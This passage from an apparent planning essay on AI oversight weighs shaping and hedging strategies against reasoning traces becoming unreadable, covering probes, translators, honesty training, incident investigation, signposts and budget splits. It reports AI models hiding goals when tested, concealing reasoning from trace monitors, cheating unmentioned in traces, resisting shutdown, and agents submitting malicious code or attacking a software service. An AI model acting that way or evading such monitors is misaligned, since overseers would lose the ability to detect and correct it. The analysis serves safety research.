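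Anthropic also set up a game in which an auditor had to discover a hidden motive that researchers had trained into a small model. Auditors with the translator succeeded only 12 to 15 percent of the time, but auditors with other tools succeeded less than 3 percent of the time. Anthropic has used the method in safety audits of two of its models, and has released code along with trained translators for several open models.

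The translator sometimes invents details, such as phrases that don't appear in the conversation, so Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods. Training also rewards an explanation for helping the third copy rebuild the state, which isn't quite the same as being true. In principle, the two copies could develop a private code that looked like ordinary English.

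The translator is also hard to use at scale because it writes hundreds of tokens for each internal state. At 300 tokens per state, a 10,000-token transcript would need 3 million tokens of explanation. A company could do this after a serious incident but not for everyday monitoring.

Translation has also had some success with continuous-thought models. The best-known are COCONUT, whose training gradually replaces written reasoning with internal states, and CODI, whose training compresses written reasoning into them. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* describes two translation approaches from 2026. Wei and colleagues trained a decoder alongside a model and matched each internal state to a written reasoning step. Dilgren and Wiegreffe partly recovered the intermediate calculations that COCONUT and CODI made in math problems.

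Both models learned from written reasoning, so researchers know roughly what the internal states should mean. A model that learned to reason in numbers purely from reward might be much harder to translate, because its reasoning would never have existed as text. Schulz's plan could accommodate such a model only if somebody built a working translator.

### Honesty training and incident investigation

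Developers can also train a model to report its own misconduct, for example by confessing after it finishes a task. This requires only a model that can answer questions, even if its trace isn't readable. Most of these methods are at an early stage, but many of the experts Taylor and colleagues interviewed thought that, with enough effort, honesty training could become a central part of oversight.

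The experts disagreed about whether this honesty would last outside training. A model might learn to be honest only when it thinks someone is checking, in which case a reassuring confession would be worse than none. A model also can't confess to problems it isn't aware of. In a personal comment published alongside a summary of the May report, Taylor says such problems, for example an isolated backdoor, are usually much harder to catch.

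Incident investigation depends less on the model's cooperation. If a company has saved the exact version of the model, its instructions, its permissions and every input it received, investigators can recreate the situation and change one detail at a time. AISI had reason to try this after Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's tests in July 2026.

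Investigators might suspect, for example, that a model attacked only because it thought nobody real was involved. They could replay the scenario, tell the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, and see whether it still attacked. The evidence would be the model's behavior, so this experiment could work even on a model that wrote no reasoning.

This hedge uses ordinary engineering, and companies could adopt it immediately. They have to adopt it before an incident, though, because they can't recover records they never made. Its main limitation is that an investigation starts after the harm. An investigation can help prevent a second leak of customer data, but would be of little use after a catastrophe that left nobody able to respond.

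### Alignment theory and brain-like AI

Theorists look for safety methods that don't depend on the details of today's models. In debate, for example, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question and a human judge picks the winner. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) cite proofs that, under idealized assumptions, an honest debater can win even against a much stronger opponent. But they knew of no leading general-purpose model trained with debate.

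Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have another proposal, Scientist AI, which would explain what it observes and answer questions with a stated degree of uncertainty, but wouldn't pursue goals. It would need quite different training from today's models and would probably be less capable for the foreseeable future, so companies in a race are unlikely to pay for it. Dung and Mai think publicly funded programs would be better placed to do so.

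They also recommend keeping some methods in reserve. For instance, if AI models began to resist being shut down, developers would benefit greatly from another training method that made resistance less likely. This is very close to RAND's idea of a hedge, since the research has to be done in advance even though developers would switch methods only if they needed to.

Safety work on brain-like AI is a more specific bet. Future AI might learn as the human brain does, with built-in drives that shape what it comes to want. The researcher Steven Byrnes has written at length about which drives make people care about one another, and whether designers could give an AI similar ones. Researchers in this area have no such AI to experiment on, and much of their work would lose its value if nobody built one. But if somebody built one soon, other researchers would struggle to catch up in time.

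Funders may overlook both kinds of work. Arb Research surveyed technical safety research in 2025 with money from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, and acknowledges that it mostly captured legible work on legible problems, meaning work that researchers could already turn into a paper. Research on AI that doesn't yet exist is seldom legible in this sense, so a funder who picked projects from such surveys would tend to favor the current paradigm.

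| Hedge | What it needs | Maturity in late 2026 | Value if AI reasons in numbers | Value if AI isn't a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | Internal states and labeled examples | Companies use simple ones | High | Some, after retraining |
| Translation into text | Internal states, a lot of computing power, and known reasoning to check against | Anthropic uses it in audits | High | Low, unless a separate language model can translate |
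| Honesty training | Control over training, and tests of whether the honesty lasts | Early research | High if it lasts | Some, if the AI can answer questions |
| Logs and investigation | Full records and saved versions of the model | Ready to use | Moderate | Moderate |
| Alignment theory | Skilled researchers and years of work | Some proofs, few practical tests | Some | High |
| Safety of brain-like AI | Neuroscience, and a good guess about future designs | Speculative | Little | High for brain-like designs only |

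### Comparing projects

A simple matrix can help a funder compare these projects. The payoffs below run from 0 to 10 and, like the probabilities, are made up for illustration. The first set of probabilities is 0.4 for readable text, 0.45 for latent reasoning and 0.15 for another paradigm. The second set, for someone more optimistic about readable text, is 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Project | Readable text | Latent reasoning | Another paradigm | Expected value, first set | Expected value, second set |
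|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace monitoring | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Internal-state tools | 5 | 7 | 2 | 5.45 | 5.1 |
| Alignment theory | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Incident response | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

For trace monitoring, the first expected value is 0.4 × 10 + 0.45 × 2 + 0.15 × 0 = 4.9.

Trace monitoring gets 2 rather than 0 under latent reasoning because many models would still write something down. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) ran a small looped model with eight passes instead of its usual four and told it to conceal a hint it had used. On logic problems, its monitorability fell from 77.9 to 41.8 percent. But monitorability stayed fairly stable on five of the eight kinds of task, and looped models weren't systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. A score of 2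 may be too low for looped models and too high for continuous-thought models, which don't need to write any reasoning.

Internal-state tools are the best choice with the first set of probabilities, and trace monitoring with the second. If the chance of another paradigm stays at 0.15, trace monitoring moves ahead once the chance of readable text passes about 0.455. Nobody knows these probabilities to within six percentage points, so a funder shouldn't give much weight to the gap between 5.45 and 4.9.

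The most robust project doesn't always have the highest expected value. Incident response is the most robust of the four in the sense that it has the best worst-case score. It scores 4 in every world, while the others score 2 or 0 in their worst worlds. But it ranks third in expected value under both sets of probabilities. A funder who chose it would give up some expected value to avoid the risk of a very low score.

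"Robust" can also mean never being far behind the best choice. Internal-state tools are at most 5 points behind the best project in any world, while incident response and trace monitoring can be 6 points behind, and theory 8. By this measure the tools are the most robust project, mainly because they are useful even when text stays readable. Similarly, one of Shell's hedges was to work harder to cut the cost of its planned Troll gas platform, which would have helped whether or not gas prices fell.

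Theory can be a useful addition to a portfolio even though it looks like a poor investment by itself in both columns, where it would come out ahead only if another paradigm were slightly more likely than not. If a funder already supports trace monitoring and internal-state tools, and only the most useful project counts in each world, that pair is worth 7.45 with the first set of probabilities. Adding incident response raises this to 7.75, while adding theory raises it to 8.05, because theory does well in the one world where the first pair does badly.

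### Breadth-first plans

*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, an essay on LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to whole safety plans. It calls most existing plans "depth-first" because they rely on a series of steps that must all succeed. It lists eight conditions behind Google's April 2025 safety plan, which it calls the best from a leading company. For example, capabilities must improve without large jumps, Google must be able to recognize dangerous capabilities, and an AI useful enough to help solve alignment must not itself be an existential threat. If each condition had an independent 90 percent chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43 percent.

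A breadth-first plan has several actions that rely on different conditions. For example, action X needs condition A, action Y works without A but needs B, and action Z works without either but needs C. The plan succeeds if any one of the three conditions holds. The essay describes Google's plan as slightly breadth-first because it aims both to train models not to pursue misaligned goals and to limit the harm if that training fails.

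The essay favors a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, which considers how humanity might reach a good outcome in four different scenarios. The essay recommends that companies publish what they would do if a step in their main plan failed, and that governments require plans for a list of possible futures. It argues that breadth matters most at the start of a plan, where the main strategies divide, so planners don't need a fallback for every small step. Using RAND's imagined worlds would be a good way to write such a plan.

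The argument is right about long chains of conditions, but it is less convincing about how much safety the fallbacks add. Y can work when A is false, but that doesn't mean B is still likely when A is false. The chance that the whole plan fails is

P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed) × P(C fails, given that A and B have failed)

If whatever broke A also tends to break B and C, the later terms could be close to 1.

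### When fallbacks fail together

Suppose that three fallbacks each fail half the time. If they fail independently, all three fail together 0.5³ = 12.5 percent of the time.

Now suppose that a common cause disables all three fallbacks 30 percent of the time. For each one still to fail half the time overall, it must fail about 29 percent of the time when the common cause is absent, since 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.286 ≈ 0.5. The chance that all three fail is then 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.286³, or about 32 percent. Total failure is more than two and a half times as likely as before, even though each fallback is just as reliable.

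With the common cause, adding a fourth fallback of the same kind would cut the risk only from about 32 to 30 percent. If failures were independent, it would halve the risk to about 6 percent. The funder would do better to find a fallback that the common cause doesn't affect, even if it worked less often on its own.

Dung and Mai looked for common causes of this kind by checking seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail, such as sudden jumps in capability, early deception by models, and collusion between AIs. The techniques that fit most easily into current training shared almost all of their weaknesses. These included training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

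Debate and representation engineering, a way of finding and changing concepts inside a model, complemented each other much better. Debate might expose an AI that could fool representation engineering by pretending to share human goals. Representation engineering avoids several of debate's weaknesses, including collusion between the debaters. But both could fail if good behavior in training didn't carry over to new situations, as could every other technique except Scientist AI.

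Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of it is unsettled. For iterated amplification, for example, their table rules out deception and collusion as weaknesses, but their text allows for both. The analysis is still useful because it gives funders a reason to prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses over a slightly more reliable one that fails when the other techniques do.

The hedges for readable reasoning have some common causes of failure too:

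- **A model that recognizes tests and hides its goals.** It could give false confessions and pass behavioral tests. It might also weaken probes, because researchers often train them on staged examples of misconduct that may not resemble the real thing.
- **A developer that refuses access.** Outside researchers would lose probes, translation and most incident investigation at once.
- **Very fast progress.** Theory and brain-like AI research would suffer most, but translation and honesty training might not be ready either.

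RAND's rule of taking failures one at a time is therefore useful for inventing hedges but poor for judging how much protection they provide together. A planner who imagined only a world of latent reasoning might list probes, translation and investigation as three separate protections without noticing that a single decision by a developer could remove them all.

Planners can fix this without considering every combination. After listing their hedges, they can ask what would have to be true for each one to work, as RAND did for the Army's plan. If several hedges depend on the same assumption, planners can add one world in which it is false. Here, that adds a world for each of the three common causes above to the original two, for a total of five. This is within RAND's limit of six and far below the 31 possible combinations. RAND's exception for combinations that clearly need attention allows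 these additions.

The added worlds can change which hedges look best. If progress is very fast, for instance, only hedges that are ready in time will help. Complete records and simple probes would probably be ready, and a company that had also saved internal states alongside readable traces could at least start building a translator.

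## Deciding when to act, and how the two kinds of action interfere

Once planners have a list of shaping and hedging actions, they could simply start all of them. Dewar and colleagues don't think this would necessarily be wrong, but it is usually impractical. Planners therefore need to know which actions have to start now. RAND's method has them answer three questions about each one:

1. How soon could the premise fail? Planners want the earliest plausible date, not the likeliest one.
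2. How well could they see the failure coming? The answer depends on their signposts.
3. How long would the action take to have its intended effect?

### The decision tree

RAND turns these questions into a decision tree with four outcomes. Suppose a family wants to protect its house from hurricanes, which come with a few days' warning, and earthquakes, which come with almost none.

- If there will be enough warning to finish the action, it can wait for the warning. The family can board up its windows once forecasters predict a storm.
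- If there will be some warning but not enough, the action should start now. Raising the house onto stilts takes months.
- If there will be no warning, but the action would still help soon after the failure, it can wait until then. The family can shut off a leaking gas line after the earthquake.
- If there will be no warning and the action would then come too late, it should start now. Bolting the house to its foundation does nothing for a house that has already slid off.

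The tree uses only the second and third questions, but the answer to the first can override its result. If a premise can't plausibly fail before 2040, an action that takes three years can wait, even if the failure would come without warning.

The answer to the third question should include any delay before work begins. The Army's budget was already fixed for two years, so it could not pay for a new action until after that. A research group that must raise money and hire people before starting has the same problem on a smaller scale.

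### Why shaping usually starts first

Dewar and colleagues say that most shaping actions should start immediately if they aren't already under way. One example is research to protect a military's technical lead, such as the research for the Army's long-range weapons. It is generally too late to start this research once the first countermeasure appears. This is the second branch of the tree, where the warning comes too late.

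They give one exception. Establishing diplomatic relations with Latvia might have helped break up the Soviet Union, but doing so before serious signs of weakness appeared, such as the fall of the Berlin Wall, might have been counterproductive. A shaping action that could provoke a strong opponent may therefore have to wait for a signpost.

Hedging actions are more often delayed, because some of them are very disruptive to an organization even if the premise holds. A company that banned AI agents from all its important systems, in case their reasoning became unreadable, would lose the agents' work from the first day. RAND allows an organization to delay such a hedge until there is clear evidence that the premise is failing or has failed.

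This seems to conflict with RAND's definition of a hedging action as something an organization does in the current planning cycle. The conflict mostly disappears if the company decides now which systems it would close to agents, who would give the order and what would trigger it, and leaves the ban itself until later.

### Readable reasoning on the tree

The public had about two days' warning of Astra's reported architecture. Hashim dates the first news report to a Tuesday, and OpenAI released the model that Thursday. People closely following controllability scores had more warning, but at most the six months between OpenAI's reassuring study in March and Astra's release in September.

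Forecasts didn't help much either. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a post on LessWrong, revisits a forecast made with data up to April 2026. The forecast's median prediction was that models could solve problems of more than 7 minutes without a reasoning trace by 2028, and it estimated 30 minutes for the end of the decade. The post estimates that Astra's figure is probably 15 to 40 minutes, so a level expected around 2030 may have arrived in 2026. This is a good reason to ask for the earliest plausible date, as RAND does, since a planner who used the median would have expected to have years left.

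| Action | Kind | Would the warning be long enough? | Would it still work after the failure? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a translator for internal states | Hedging | No, it takes years | Too late for the first opaque models | Start now |
| Save internal states alongside readable traces | Hedging | No, a useful collection takes time | No, the readable traces would be gone | Start now |
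| Keep traces out of training | Shaping | No, the damage can be hard to see | Only for models trained afterwards | Start now |
| Agree with rivals on a limit to unwritten computation | Shaping | No, negotiations are slow | Poorly, because rivals would already depend on the new designs | Start now |
| Take AI agents off the most sensitive systems | Hedging | Probably, if the plan is ready | Yes, unless the harm has already happened | Wait, but write the plan now |

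For the translator, it doesn't matter whether two days or six months is the right figure. A planner should start now either way, because if there was some warning, it wasn't enough, and if there was none, research begun afterwards would come too late.

### Choosing signposts and thresholds

An unambiguous signpost can be hard to find, as the Army 21 workshop found when it looked for signs that the United Nations was becoming the world's policeman. A single UN intervention wouldn't settle the matter, and neither would interventions on three of the next four possible occasions. Planners had to weigh each intervention against events that pointed the other way and judge when the evidence for the change was strong enough.

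The length of a model's reasoning trace would be a poor signpost for the same reason. A short trace could mean hidden reasoning, an easy problem or a better model, as Raschka argued in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026).

Controllability is a better measure, although high scores are much harder to fake than low ones. A model that follows instructions about its trace has shown that it can, while one that ignores them may be unable to follow them or may be pretending it can't. Planners should therefore take a rise in the score more seriously than a reassuringly low score.

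The thresholds below are proposals, and planners should adjust them to their own tasks. The middle column gives the level at which effort should start moving from shaping to hedging. The last column gives the level at which overseers should stop relying on traces for that task.

| Signpost | Move effort towards hedging | Stop relying on traces for this task |
|---|---|---|
| Length of problem a model solves without a trace | A quarter of the time a skilled person would need to plan the dangerous task | The full time a skilled person would need |
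| Controllability in OpenAI's test | 10 percent | 50 percent, unless tests show that the model can't hide the reasoning this task needs |
| Planted sabotage caught by a monitor that reads traces | Below 95 percent | Below 90 percent |
| Steps of computation between written tokens | Twice GPT-4's | Whatever level lets a model plan the task unwritten in tests |

The controllability thresholds would have worked reasonably well in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol would have crossed the first and Astra the second, giving planners one model generation to shift their effort. But it is easy to pick thresholds that fit past models, and these might do worse on the next one.

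The sabotage test needs enough planted attempts to distinguish a 95 percent detection rate from a 90 percent one. If a monitor's true detection rate is 90 percent, a test with 100 attempts will usually give a result between 84 and 96 percent, which is too wide because it includes 95. With 400 attempts, the range narrows to about 87 to 93 percent.

Such a test takes a lot of resources, so it makes sense to start with the measurements that take the fewest. RAND allows for signposts that planners start watching only after another has been triggered. Here the first could be perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. A developer can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, so it would give an early warning, given the link draganover describes between pretraining and unwritten reasoning. An unusually low perplexity could trigger a test of unwritten reasoning, and a bad result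 there could trigger the full set of planted sabotage attempts.

Signposts can also fail because nobody has built the right test. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, noted in October that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had higher controllability than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the controllability benchmark didn't exist yet. People who had followed only OpenAI's scores would have thought the problem began later than it did. Researchers who build a new test should run it on older models and on every leading developer's models.

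An old test can also become too easy. The LessWrong post on Astra used 37 benchmarks, and Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of them. This is partly why the estimate of its unwritten reasoning ranges so widely, from 8 minutes to an hour. Someone needs to make harder tests before models reach the top scores on the current ones.

Incidents make poor signposts because people may discover them late. Winter mentions that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a software service, in May 2026, and that independent researchers had only recently discovered the attack when the article appeared in November.

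Someone also has to receive the readings. RAND's planners sometimes assigned a signpost to another organization. For example, they left foreign weapons technology to the intelligence services. In Europe, the AI Office, which oversees general-purpose AI models, could fill this role for AI. According to Constantin, reports on monitorability are filed with the office under the EU's code of practice. These filings would help safety researchers elsewhere only if the office published the results or acted on them.

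### When to stop shaping

A tripped signpost doesn't by itself mean that shaping has failed. The damage may be repairable, as Anwar and colleagues showed for three models whose traces they had deliberately made worse. Planners should first find out how the failure is happening and whether any of their shaping actions affects it. If none does, as when the failure comes from better pretraining, extra effort should go to hedging.

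It would still be a mistake to drop the rule against training on traces. Cheng quotes the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in which Google analyzed a small training run that exposed traces to training pressure. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent over the run, while talk of hacking in its traces fell by 61 percent. The share of cheating that went unmentioned in the trace rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent. In a comparable run without this exposure, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant.

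Google's run was small and no production model came out of it, but the comparison is close to ideal for judging the rule. It suggests that the rule prevents a separate kind of damage that would add to the damage from pretraining. The rule also takes little effort to follow. Planners should therefore keep it long after they stop expecting it to preserve the premise.

More expensive shaping actions need a stricter test. A company could test two monitors on the same planted sabotage attempts, one that sees traces and actions and one that sees only actions. If the first catches hardly any more than the second on several kinds of task, the company is spending money to preserve something that adds little to its monitoring. A single such result would be weak evidence, but waiting for several model generations would be too slow after a jump like Astra's. It seems better to require bad results from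 two different measurements of the same model than from one measurement of two successive models.

Planners might also give up a premise in exchange for something better. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, thinks that safety gains might justify training on reasoning steps. A developer making this trade should at least have the replacement working before it gives up the reasoning traces.

Planners can often narrow a premise instead of abandoning it. For example, a company could keep defending the premise that traces reveal misbehavior that would take a skilled person more than an hour of thought, while finding other protections against misbehavior that would take less.

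### How shaping buys time

Shaping can be worthwhile even if the premise will eventually fail, because it gives hedges time to mature. Suppose the premise has the same chance q of failing each year, and the hedge needs T years of work. The chance that the hedge is ready before the premise fails is

P = (1 − q)^T

If the yearly chance of failure is 40 percent, a hedge that takes three years to prepare will be ready in time with probability 0.6³, or about 22 percent. If shaping halves the yearly chance of failure to 20 percent, that probability rises to 0.8³, or about 51 percent.

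| Yearly chance that the premise fails | One-year hedge | Two-year hedge | Three-year hedge | Five-year hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 36% | 22% | 8% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% |

Shaping helps the three-year hedge most, raising its chance of being ready in time by about 30 percentage points. A one-year hedge has decent odds without shaping, and a five-year hedge is more likely than not to be late even with the extra time.

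The extra time from shaping helps only if someone uses it to prepare the hedge. If the three-year hedge starts a year late, its chance of being ready in time falls from 51 to 41 percent with shaping, and from 22 to 13 percent without it. If nobody ever starts the hedge, shaping only postpones the failure, from an average of 2.5 years away to five.

The yearly chance of losing readable reasoning probably rises over time instead of staying constant. If it were 20 percent in the first year, 40 in the second and 60 in the third, a three-year hedge would have about a 19 percent chance of being ready in time, or 50 percent if shaping halved each yearly figure. These results are close to the earlier ones, but delay does more harm. If the yearly chance reached 80 percent in the fourth year, starting a year late without shaping would cut the hedge's chance of being ready in time from 19 percent to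 about 4.

The formula also treats failure as a single event, whereas traces have gradually been getting less informative. A late hedge is still useful because it shortens the period in which overseers have neither good traces nor a replacement.

Shaping isn't always worth the money, even on these terms. If the yearly chance were 90 percent and the best available shaping action cut it to 85 percent, the chance of a three-year hedge being ready in time would rise only from 0.1 percent to 0.3 percent. Planners in this situation should look for a hedge they can finish in months.

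It is hard to say what could halve the chance for readable reasoning. One candidate is OpenAI's recent proposal to pace AI development by capping perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov used open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. At a fixed perplexity, their general capability still rose 52 percent as fast as that of the best open-weight models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 percent. If this result carries over to the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

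Halving the speed of progress wouldn't necessarily halve the chance that traces fail. A cap might do more to protect traces than to slow progress in general, because it acts directly on pretraining. But OpenAI found that reinforcement learning can raise controllability, and a cap wouldn't prevent that.

Three years may also be too long. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all forecast that AI would probably become good enough to replace a company's human AI researchers during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They were reacting to an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI models, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate. If they are right, a three-year hedge that starts now would be ready about two years after companies most need it.

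AI might speed up work on the hedge too. If both the hedge and the decline of the premise went twice as fast, the odds would stay the same. The premise's yearly chance of surviving would fall from 0.6 to 0.36, the hedge would need 1.5 years instead of 3, and 0.36^1.5 is again about 22 percent. So the odds depend on whether AI speeds up oversight research as much as it speeds up the work that makes oversight harder. Companies can influence this by choosing which research their AI models work on.

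### When a hedge weakens shaping

Hedging and shaping can also interfere with each other. Dewar and colleagues use the example of meeting a wild animal. The right shaping action is to stand your ground and look fierce. Backing away to get a head start is a hedge, but it may provoke the attack you were trying to prevent.

The equivalent worry for AI is that building substitutes for readable traces will make developers more willing to give up the traces. A company that wants a more efficient but opaque architecture could argue that its probes and translators make readable traces unnecessary. The Frontier Model Forum's norm comes close to encouraging this argument, because it calls for restraint only until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal states as from its trace. Each advance in reading internal states therefore brings the norm closer to expiring. Some people want a firmer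 rule for this reason. Hashim reports that they see any step that might weaken monitorability as "crossing the Rubicon", which no company should do for the sake of performance.

Losing the traces wouldn't matter much if a substitute were as good. The danger is that a company will call a substitute good enough when it isn't.

The best reply to the worry is that a lack of substitutes didn't stop OpenAI from releasing Astra. *Astra is hard to monitor* says that the company used no other techniques for looking inside its models. Most of the decline also seems to come from improvements that developers would have made anyway, so hedging probably didn't cause it.

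The reply is weaker for architecture, which companies choose deliberately. Having a plausible replacement might well sway a developer deciding whether to run many more loops or to drop written reasoning entirely, and one case can't rule this out.

RAND suggests developing such hedges in absolute secrecy or delaying visible ones until shaping is clearly failing. Neither works well here, because outside researchers need to publish their methods so that others can check them, and waiting would make most of the hedges late, as the decision tree showed.

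A better option is to set a public standard that a substitute must meet before it counts as a replacement for traces. For example, developers could agree that outsiders must test the substitute on models whose traces are still readable, and that it must catch as many planted sabotage attempts as a trace monitor does. Researchers could then work openly on translators without giving anyone an excuse to drop traces early. It would also help to start with hedges that are useful alongside traces, such as probes, because nobody has to present them as a replacement.

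People who work on climate policy have long had a similar argument about whether preparing for a warmer world weakens support for cutting emissions. Experiments on the public can test whether this psychological effect exists, but the results wouldn't transfer well to a few AI executives who know the technology and face direct competition. A more relevant experiment would describe an opaque but more efficient architecture to research managers at AI companies and ask how large a saving would persuade them to use it. Half would first read about a promising translator. If that half accepted a much smaller saving, the worry would deserve more weight than it has now.

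### When shaping weakens a hedge

The opposite worry is that protecting traces creates a false sense of security. If overseers can read what a model is thinking, or believe they can, they have less reason to build other safeguards. People who campaign to preserve traces also have to keep stressing how valuable traces are, which may lead some of their audience to trust traces too much.

OpenAI's situation in September fits this worry. It had spent more than a year protecting and studying reasoning traces, and *Astra is hard to monitor* describes it as only then trying to build up a range of other methods. This isn't proof, because the other methods were immature, and a company that had never cared about traces might have had no substitutes either.

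People who campaign for traces can reply that they never called traces sufficient. In the abstract of their 2025 paper, Korbak and colleagues described monitoring as imperfect and recommended investing in it alongside existing safety methods. Shaping also helps the hedges directly, since researchers need readable traces to train and check translators. OpenAI noticed the decline early partly because it had put so much work into measuring monitorability.

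This is a good defense of the research, but a busy company can still rely on whatever works today, despite a warning in an abstract. Companies could guard against this with regular drills in which the safety team investigates a planted problem without access to traces. Comparing the team's results with and without traces would show how dependent the company had become on them. If the team could find almost nothing without traces, the company would learn, while it still had them to help, that it needed to work harder on its hedges.

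## Dividing a budget between shaping and hedging

An organization that has worked out which actions must start now will often find that it can't pay for all of them. The simplest way to divide the money between shaping and hedging is to ask how much each would reduce the expected loss:

expected loss = p(s) × D(h)

Planners spend s on shaping and h on hedging. The premise fails with probability p(s), which falls as s increases. If it fails, the damage is D(h), which falls as h increases. Planners can measure the damage in dollars, lives or anything else they want to avoid, as long as they use the same scale throughout.

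*Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (Ehrlich and Becker, 1972) named this pair of choices, and economists have studied them since. Self-protection lowers the probability of a loss, like shaping, and self-insurance lowers its size, like hedging. In the cyberattack example from *Strategic Risk Reduction* (Chong, 2026), firewalls and phishing training are self-protection, while backups and incident response are self-insurance. Economists such as Courbage, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Prevention and Precaution*, use "prevention" for both, whereas most people would use it only for self-protection.

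Ehrlich and Becker also considered ordinary insurance, which an organization buys from someone else. It matters less for AI oversight, since a payout wouldn't reveal a model's reasoning. Chong leaves it out and asks how to combine the other two.

### Where the last dollar should go

Suppose a planner moves one dollar from hedging to shaping. The extra shaping reduces the expected loss by −p′(s) × D(h), and the lost hedging increases it by −p(s) × D′(h), where the primes mean the change per extra dollar. If the first amount is larger, the planner should keep moving money. At the best split the two are equal, and dividing both by p(s) × D(h) gives

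−p′(s)/p(s) = −D′(h)/D(h)

The left side is the proportional cut in probability from the last dollar spent on shaping, and the right side is the proportional cut in damage from the last dollar spent on hedging. The last dollar spent on each should therefore buy the same proportional reduction. Cutting the probability from 60 to 54 percent is worth the same as cutting the damage from 100 to 90.

For example, suppose a planner has 10 units to spend, and that

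p(s) = 0.6/(1 + s/4) and D(h) = 100/(1 + h/2)

Four units of shaping halve the probability, and two units of hedging halve the damage. With no spending, the expected loss would be 60.

| Shaping | Hedging | Probability of failure | Damage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 60% | 16.7 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 8 | 40% | 20.0 | 8.0 |
| 4 | 6 | 30% | 25.0 | 7.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 24% | 33.3 | 8.0 |
| 8 | 2 | 20% | 50.0 | 10.0 |
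| 10 | 0 | 17.1% | 100.0 | 17.1 |

The best split is 4 units of shaping and 6 of hedging, where the proportional returns on shaping, 1/(4 + s), and on hedging, 1/(2 + h), both equal one eighth. The expected loss is a third higher than this minimum if the whole budget goes to hedging, and more than twice the minimum if it all goes to shaping. The planner doesn't need to be precise, because any amount of shaping between 2 and 6 units gives an expected loss within 7 percent of the best.

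### Why the starting probability drops out

Neither the starting 0.6 chance of failure nor the starting damage of 100 affects the best split. If the chance were 0.06, every expected loss in the table would be a tenth as large, and 4 and 6 would still be the best split. Two planners can therefore disagree widely about how likely a premise is to fail and still agree on how to divide a fixed budget, provided they agree on what each dollar would achieve.

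*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) gave a similar result using a much more elaborate model of how a developer should divide its computing power between safety and other uses. Scaling the starting probability of catastrophe changed only the level of risk, as long as a 12-month pause still cut the risk by the same proportion. Different judgments about how much a pause would help had a larger effect. Across them, the estimated productivity of safety work ranged from 0.060 to 0.117 per month, and the risk under one policy ranged from 43 to 58 percent.

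The starting probability does affect the size of the budget, since a smaller risk would justify less spending. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reasons that if US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. Jones concludes that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on AI risk would be justified in most of the scenarios considered, although the right amount depends on how effective the spending is.

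Changing the budget can then change the split. Suppose the planner in the example can choose how much to spend, and weighs a unit of money the same as a unit of damage. With a starting probability of 0.6, the planner should spend about 9.7 units and divide them much as before. With 0.06, it should spend about 1.5 units, all on hedging, because the first units spent on hedging achieve more than the first units spent on shaping.

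### When part of the risk is out of reach

The example assumes that enough shaping could push the probability as low as the planner likes. Often it can't. Suppose that 0.4 of the 0.6 comes from routes to failure that nobody can influence, so that

p(s) = 0.4 + 0.2/(1 + s/4)

Four units of shaping now lower the probability only from 60 to 50 percent, so the old split gives an expected loss of 0.5 × 25 = 12.5. Putting everything into hedging still gives an expected loss of 10, and no other split does better. With a budget of 10 units, spending the first unit on shaping is slightly worse than spending it on hedging. Doubling the budget to 20 units would make some shaping worthwhile, but only about 1.5 units.

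The best split depends on the share of the risk that shaping cannot reach. If the probabilities were 0.04 out of 0.06, the best split would be the same. In this example, shaping gets none of the budget once that share reaches two thirds.

To estimate how much of the risk shaping cannot reduce, planners can give each route to failure a rough share of the total probability, then add up the shares of the routes with no workable shaping action. For readable reasoning, the total could be large, since no existing norm restrains better pretraining. Someone who put 70 percent of the risk on those routes should spend most of a new budget on hedging, unless a cap on pretraining became realistic and allowed shaping to reduce that part of the risk.

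Cheap shaping actions would still be worth funding. The smooth formula ignores that planners buy particular actions, some of which reduce risk a lot for their cost. Suppose that checking for accidental training on traces costs 0.1 units and lowers the probability of failure from 60 to 55 percent. This is an 8 percent reduction for 1 percent of the budget. The last 0.1 units of hedging would reduce the damage by less than 1 percent, so the planner should pay for the check first. The formula also leaves out the extra time that shaping gives hedges to mature, which is another reason not to cut shaping to zero.

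### When splitting is a mistake

Dividing the money is a good idea only if the proportional returns on each side diminish. Suppose instead that every unit of shaping cuts the remaining probability by 15 percent and every unit of hedging cuts the remaining damage by 20 percent, however much the planner has already spent. The expected loss is then

60 × 0.85^s × 0.8^h

Each unit moved from shaping to hedging improves the result, so the planner should put everything into hedging. This gives a result of 6.4, compared with 8.7 for an even split and 11.8 for all shaping (lower is better). If the two percentages were equal, every split would give the same result.

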